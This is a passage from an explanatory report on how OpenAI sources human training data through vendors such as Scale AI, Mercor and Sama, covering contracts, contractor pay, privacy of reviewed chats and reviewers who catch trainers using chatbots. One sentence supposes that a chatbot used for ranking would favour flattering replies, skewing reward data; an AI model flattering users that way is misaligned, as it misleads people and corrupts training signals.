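404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the report came out, when it pointed to a help page, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had already stated, on a help page saved in August, that outside service providers may access users' content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. But someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably did not know people might read their chats.

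Constantin argued that removing usernames does not free OpenAI from its duty to inform people in Europe. In September 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that this duty applies when a company collects personal data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. The ruling does not settle whether a help page is enough notice.

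## Vendors, contractors and the control of their work

Many AI trainers have no contract with OpenAI. They work for a vendor that manages them and can dismiss them, but Human Data writes their instructions.

| | OpenAI's part | The vendor's part |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them and judges the results | Passes them on, and may add its own rules |
| Pay | Agrees a price with the vendor | Decides what trainers earn |
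| Discipline | Can reject poor data | Removes trainers from projects |

The first row comes from OpenAI's job postings. The other two rows come mainly from what OpenAI and two vendors, Sama and Mercor, have told reporters, so other vendors may work differently.

A recruiter may also find candidates for the vendor, and on large projects some trainers review the work of others. Trainers may not know whose model they are training. Josh Dzieza gave an example in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried in translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A writer he called Katya followed a recruiter's advertisement to Mercor, where she joined hundreds of people writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Managers called the company that had ordered the work only "the client". OpenAI has been a Mercor customer,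 but nothing ties it to Katya's project.

### How OpenAI buys human data

OpenAI's *Strategic Sourcing* (2026), a job posting dated January 30, gives the most detail on these contracts. OpenAI wanted someone with at least seven years' experience in purchasing or similar work to manage suppliers of "Human Data & Research Services".

The manager would handle a supplier from first request to renewal. Requests and approvals go through Zip, a purchasing tool, and contracts go through Ironclad. The manager would work with OpenAI's lawyers and finance staff to draft a schedule of prices and a statement of work, which sets out what the supplier must deliver. The manager would then track spending against approval limits, monitor how much OpenAI uses each supplier, and warn of problems early. The manager would also handle renewals, amendments and expansions, and keep records for audits and forecasts.

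This manager would run only small and medium-sized deals. More senior purchasing staff handle "large, complex, and novel engagements", so OpenAI evidently had enough suppliers by early 2026 to sort them into tiers.

Purchasing staff seem to manage the contract while Human Data's operations staff manage the work. OpenAI lists "Human Data Ops" first among the groups the manager must work with to resolve stalled deals, ahead of research, finance, legal, privacy and security. But the roles overlap. OpenAI also expected the aide to Human Data's leaders to negotiate deals, consulting Procurement as one of several departments, so Human Data can apparently take the lead on a deal that matters to it.

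*The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, an undated article by Stephanie Palazzolo in The Information, reports that "a centralized data team" manages OpenAI's relationships with labeling firms. At some other AI companies, it says, individual teams or even single researchers strike their own contracts. The passage does not name OpenAI's team, but it is most likely Human Data. Central control should make it easier to compare vendors and to drop one.

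### The break with Scale AI

In 2025, OpenAI dropped Scale AI, one of its oldest vendors, which had supplied some of the InstructGPT labelers. That June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, as Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

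A spokesperson said OpenAI had started winding down its work with Scale before Meta's investment. Over the previous 6 to 12 months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide, because it was now building reasoning models and agents. Scale had started with simple labeling of text and images, although it had since recruited people with doctorates and nursing degrees. The spokesperson also said Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs.

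The timing suggests another motive, since a vendor learns what its customers are trying to teach their models, and Meta competes with OpenAI. Google, another customer, also planned to leave Scale, according to a Reuters report that Metz cites. Right after Meta's deal with Scale, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested at a conference in Paris that OpenAI's relationship with Scale would continue. She argued that acquisitions were bound to happen and that OpenAI did not want to "ice the ecosystem" over them.

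Friar's remark is hard to reconcile with a decision already made, but Forbes had also reported that OpenAI had been reducing its work with Scale for months. Both motives probably mattered, with Meta's stake turning a gradual reduction into an exit. OpenAI still recommended Scale's coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in February 2026.

### Mercor and its rivals

Mercor is the best-documented vendor since then. Three founders started it in 2023 as a recruiting platform that used AI to interview engineers, and it began supplying experts when AI developers kept asking for them. By June 2025, OpenAI was relying increasingly on newer providers such as Mercor, according to Metz's unnamed source. In 2026, Mercor was still naming OpenAI among its top customers to potential investors, The Information reported in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

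OpenAI's total spending on human data is not public, but Mercor's accounts give a sense of scale. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it, or roughly $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but how much each company paid is unknown. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on the accounts.

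OpenAI has other vendors to choose from. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, describes Surge AI as the industry's other major provider of human ratings besides Scale, though this does not establish that OpenAI uses it now. New competitors can also grow quickly. Handshake, once a job site for graduates, increased its annualized revenue from AI training from at most $10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Palazzolo argued that such startups have little to protect them from competition, which would give OpenAI more leverage in negotiations.

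Relying on a shared vendor has risks. Mercor confirmed a major data breach in spring 2026, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Besides personal data, the breach may have exposed how AI companies select and label data and plan their training, according to The Next Web (2026). Human Data's instructions contain this kind of information, because they describe what researchers want a model to learn. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but had not paused its projects by early April.

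Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is courting Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In December 2026, founders of its competitors Micro1 and Scale AI criticized it for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's Russian news report *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The critics gain if customers leave Mercor, but OpenAI faces much the same question it faced with Scale about what else a vendor does with what it learns.

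### Catching trainers who use AI

Some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 22, 2026). OpenAI's own staff can't read everything produced at that size, so some trainers check the work of others, which includes catching those who have a chatbot do it for them.

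Cox interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects, two of them through Mercor. All three said reviewers may not use AI themselves. The reviewers' instructions also ban the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation. They rule out GPTZero and other AI detectors as "not reliable". It isn't clear whether OpenAI or a vendor wrote these instructions.

Reviewers have to rely on their own judgment instead. They look for repeated words, chatbot-like punctuation such as too many em dashes, and work finished suspiciously fast. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern and never to tell trainers what aroused suspicion, because that would make cheating easier to hide. Reviewers also post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-generated, and one person told Cox that "usually the answer is yes."

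Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one called it the fastest way to be thrown off a project. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

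Mercor also said it invests heavily in "tools and systems to detect misuse". These could be consistent with the ban on detectors if they monitor how people work instead of analyzing their prose. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer before starting. A record of someone pasting text from a chatbot would be much better evidence than an em dash, but Mercor has not explained which tools it uses on OpenAI's projects.

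### What undisclosed AI text does to the data

Cox links the problem to model collapse, in which models get worse as they are trained further on AI-generated text. A model tends to reproduce the most common patterns in its training data and lose the rare ones. Training the next model on that output removes more of the variety and carries over mistakes.

AI text is not always harmful, and Human Data makes synthetic data on purpose. Researchers know where that data came from, so they can filter it, test it or limit how much they use. They can't do this with a chatbot's answer that they believe a doctor wrote.

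The harm also depends on the task. When a trainer lets a chatbot rank several replies, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences. If the chatbot ranks flattering replies higher, the ratings will reward flattery, one of the faults Project Lily's reviewers are supposed to find. When a chatbot writes questions for an evaluation, it may leave out the problems that models handle worst.

An honest trainer who is wrongly accused loses income and, if reviewers keep their reasons secret, has little chance to answer the charge. The project also loses someone whom staff have already screened and calibrated. Careful writers who like dashes, or people who write formulaic English as a second language, may be at particular risk of false accusation.

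No error rates for these reviews are public, but a hypothetical example shows the trade-off. If 500 of 10,000 trainers used AI, a reviewer who suspected 80% of them and 5% of the 9,500 honest trainers would catch 400 AI users but wrongly suspect 475 honest trainers.

| Rule for removing someone | AI users caught | AI users missed | Honest trainers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer is suspicious | 400 | 100 | 475 |
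| Two reviewers are both suspicious | 320 | 180 | About 24 |

Under the first rule, more than half of the people removed are innocent, even though each reviewer correctly clears 95% of honest trainers. Requiring a second opinion almost eliminates false accusations but lets 80 more AI users stay. It helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both distrust em dashes. The SWE-bench reviewers probably made the same mistakes as each other too.

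Checks for AI-generated text would not catch every kind of bad data. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others rated prompts too. Cox did not say that this happened on an OpenAI project.

On a large project that is probably right. If careful trainers pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and one trainer in 20 sabotages the work by reversing that judgment, the share of correct choices falls only to

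$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77$$

On a project with five trainers, one saboteur who does a fifth of the work would bring it down to 68%. One bad trainer can therefore do more damage on small expert projects, which Human Data also runs, although staff on those projects can read more of the work.

### Sama's workers in Kenya

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is the best-known report on labor conditions in OpenAI's supply chain. It covers work from 2021 and 2022 by Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, which OpenAI hired to label text for a tool that would detect toxic content. The tool later became part of ChatGPT. The investigation drew on payslips, contracts and interviews with four of the workers.

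About three dozen people worked in three teams, covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some of the passages graphically described child abuse, torture or suicide. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or about one every two minutes at the upper end. Sama said the figure was 70. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions.

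The contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, workers took home $1.32 to $2 of that, or 11% to 16%. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said workers earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the contract price also had to cover its buildings, benefits and supervisors. Mercor pays its contractors a far larger share of its revenue, but the comparison is rough because they presumably pay their own taxes and work at home on their own computers.

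OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had set no productivity targets itself. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse work without penalty. These statements suggest that OpenAI relied on Sama's assurances.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. Sama said OpenAI's instructions referred to some illegal categories, and it ended the pilot and canceled all its other OpenAI work eight months early. OpenAI said it had never meant to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Workers told Perrigo that managers had instead attributed the cancellation to TIME's critical article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without their monthly bonus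 of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

### Pay and security since 2025

Reported pay is now much higher, at least for experts. OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to teach its models entry-level finance work for Project Mercury, according to October 2025 Bloomberg reporting relayed by Particle.news' *OpenAI Taps 100+ Ex-Bankers for 'Project Mercury' to Train AI*. Candidates had a 20-minute interview with a chatbot and took tests on financial statements and modeling. Those hired wrote prompts, built models of deals such as mergers, and refined the AI's output.

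| Work | Hourly pay | Date | For OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling toxic text in Kenya | $1.32–$2 after tax | 2021–2022 | Yes |
| Project Mercury, former bankers | About $150 | October 2025 | Yes |
| Copywriting job that led Katya to Mercor | From $45 advertised | Reported March 2026 | Unknown |
| Project Lily, rating chats | More than $50 | September 2026 | Yes |
| Civil rights lawyers | $400 advertised | October 2026 | Unknown |

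The lawyers' rate comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and is near the top of the market. Advertised pay varies widely even for similar work. For work in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found Surge AI advertising $300 an hour on December 4, 2026, and another platform, Volga Partners, $24. Those figures are for jobs open to US residents and don't show what trainers elsewhere earn or what OpenAI pays.

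An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when the hours are uncertain. Someone who gets ten hours a week at $150 earns as much as someone who works 40 hours at $37.50. Katya's first project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled. She had been saving for a deposit on an apartment. Mercor emailed her on a Sunday evening to offer another project, with a training call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

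Other workers in Dzieza's feature had similar trouble. In a passage quoted by Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), workers waiting for tasks in the evening asked how long the work would last and, when nobody answered, swapped tips for staying awake. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dropped thousands of data labelers in 2025, then hired them back for a similar project. These accounts concern Mercor in general, so they show the conditions OpenAI's trainers may work under, but not how trainers were treated on any particular OpenAI project.

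Contractors have also sued Mercor. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the plaintiffs allege that the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims". If a court finds that clients received monitoring data, it will be harder for those clients to argue that only the vendor supervised the contractors.

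### Human Data's responsibility

No public evidence connects Human Data to the Sama contracts. That work ended in March 2022, about ten months before the earliest dated public mention of the team. When one worker was unsure how to label a disturbing story, she asked OpenAI's researchers.

Today the team has some influence over conditions even where a vendor sets the wages. Its program managers agree budgets with researchers, write the instructions and define acceptable quality. A tight budget limits what a vendor can pay, and a change of research plans can end a project suddenly. Frequent rule changes, which one Project Lily reviewer complained about, make it harder for trainers to do well and keep their places.

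OpenAI could use its contracts to require minimum pay, notice before a project ends, or a way to appeal an accusation of using AI. The January 2026 posting for a sourcing manager mentions prices, internal policies and compliance, but does not list working conditions among the manager's duties. OpenAI has not published the contracts, so they may contain such terms.
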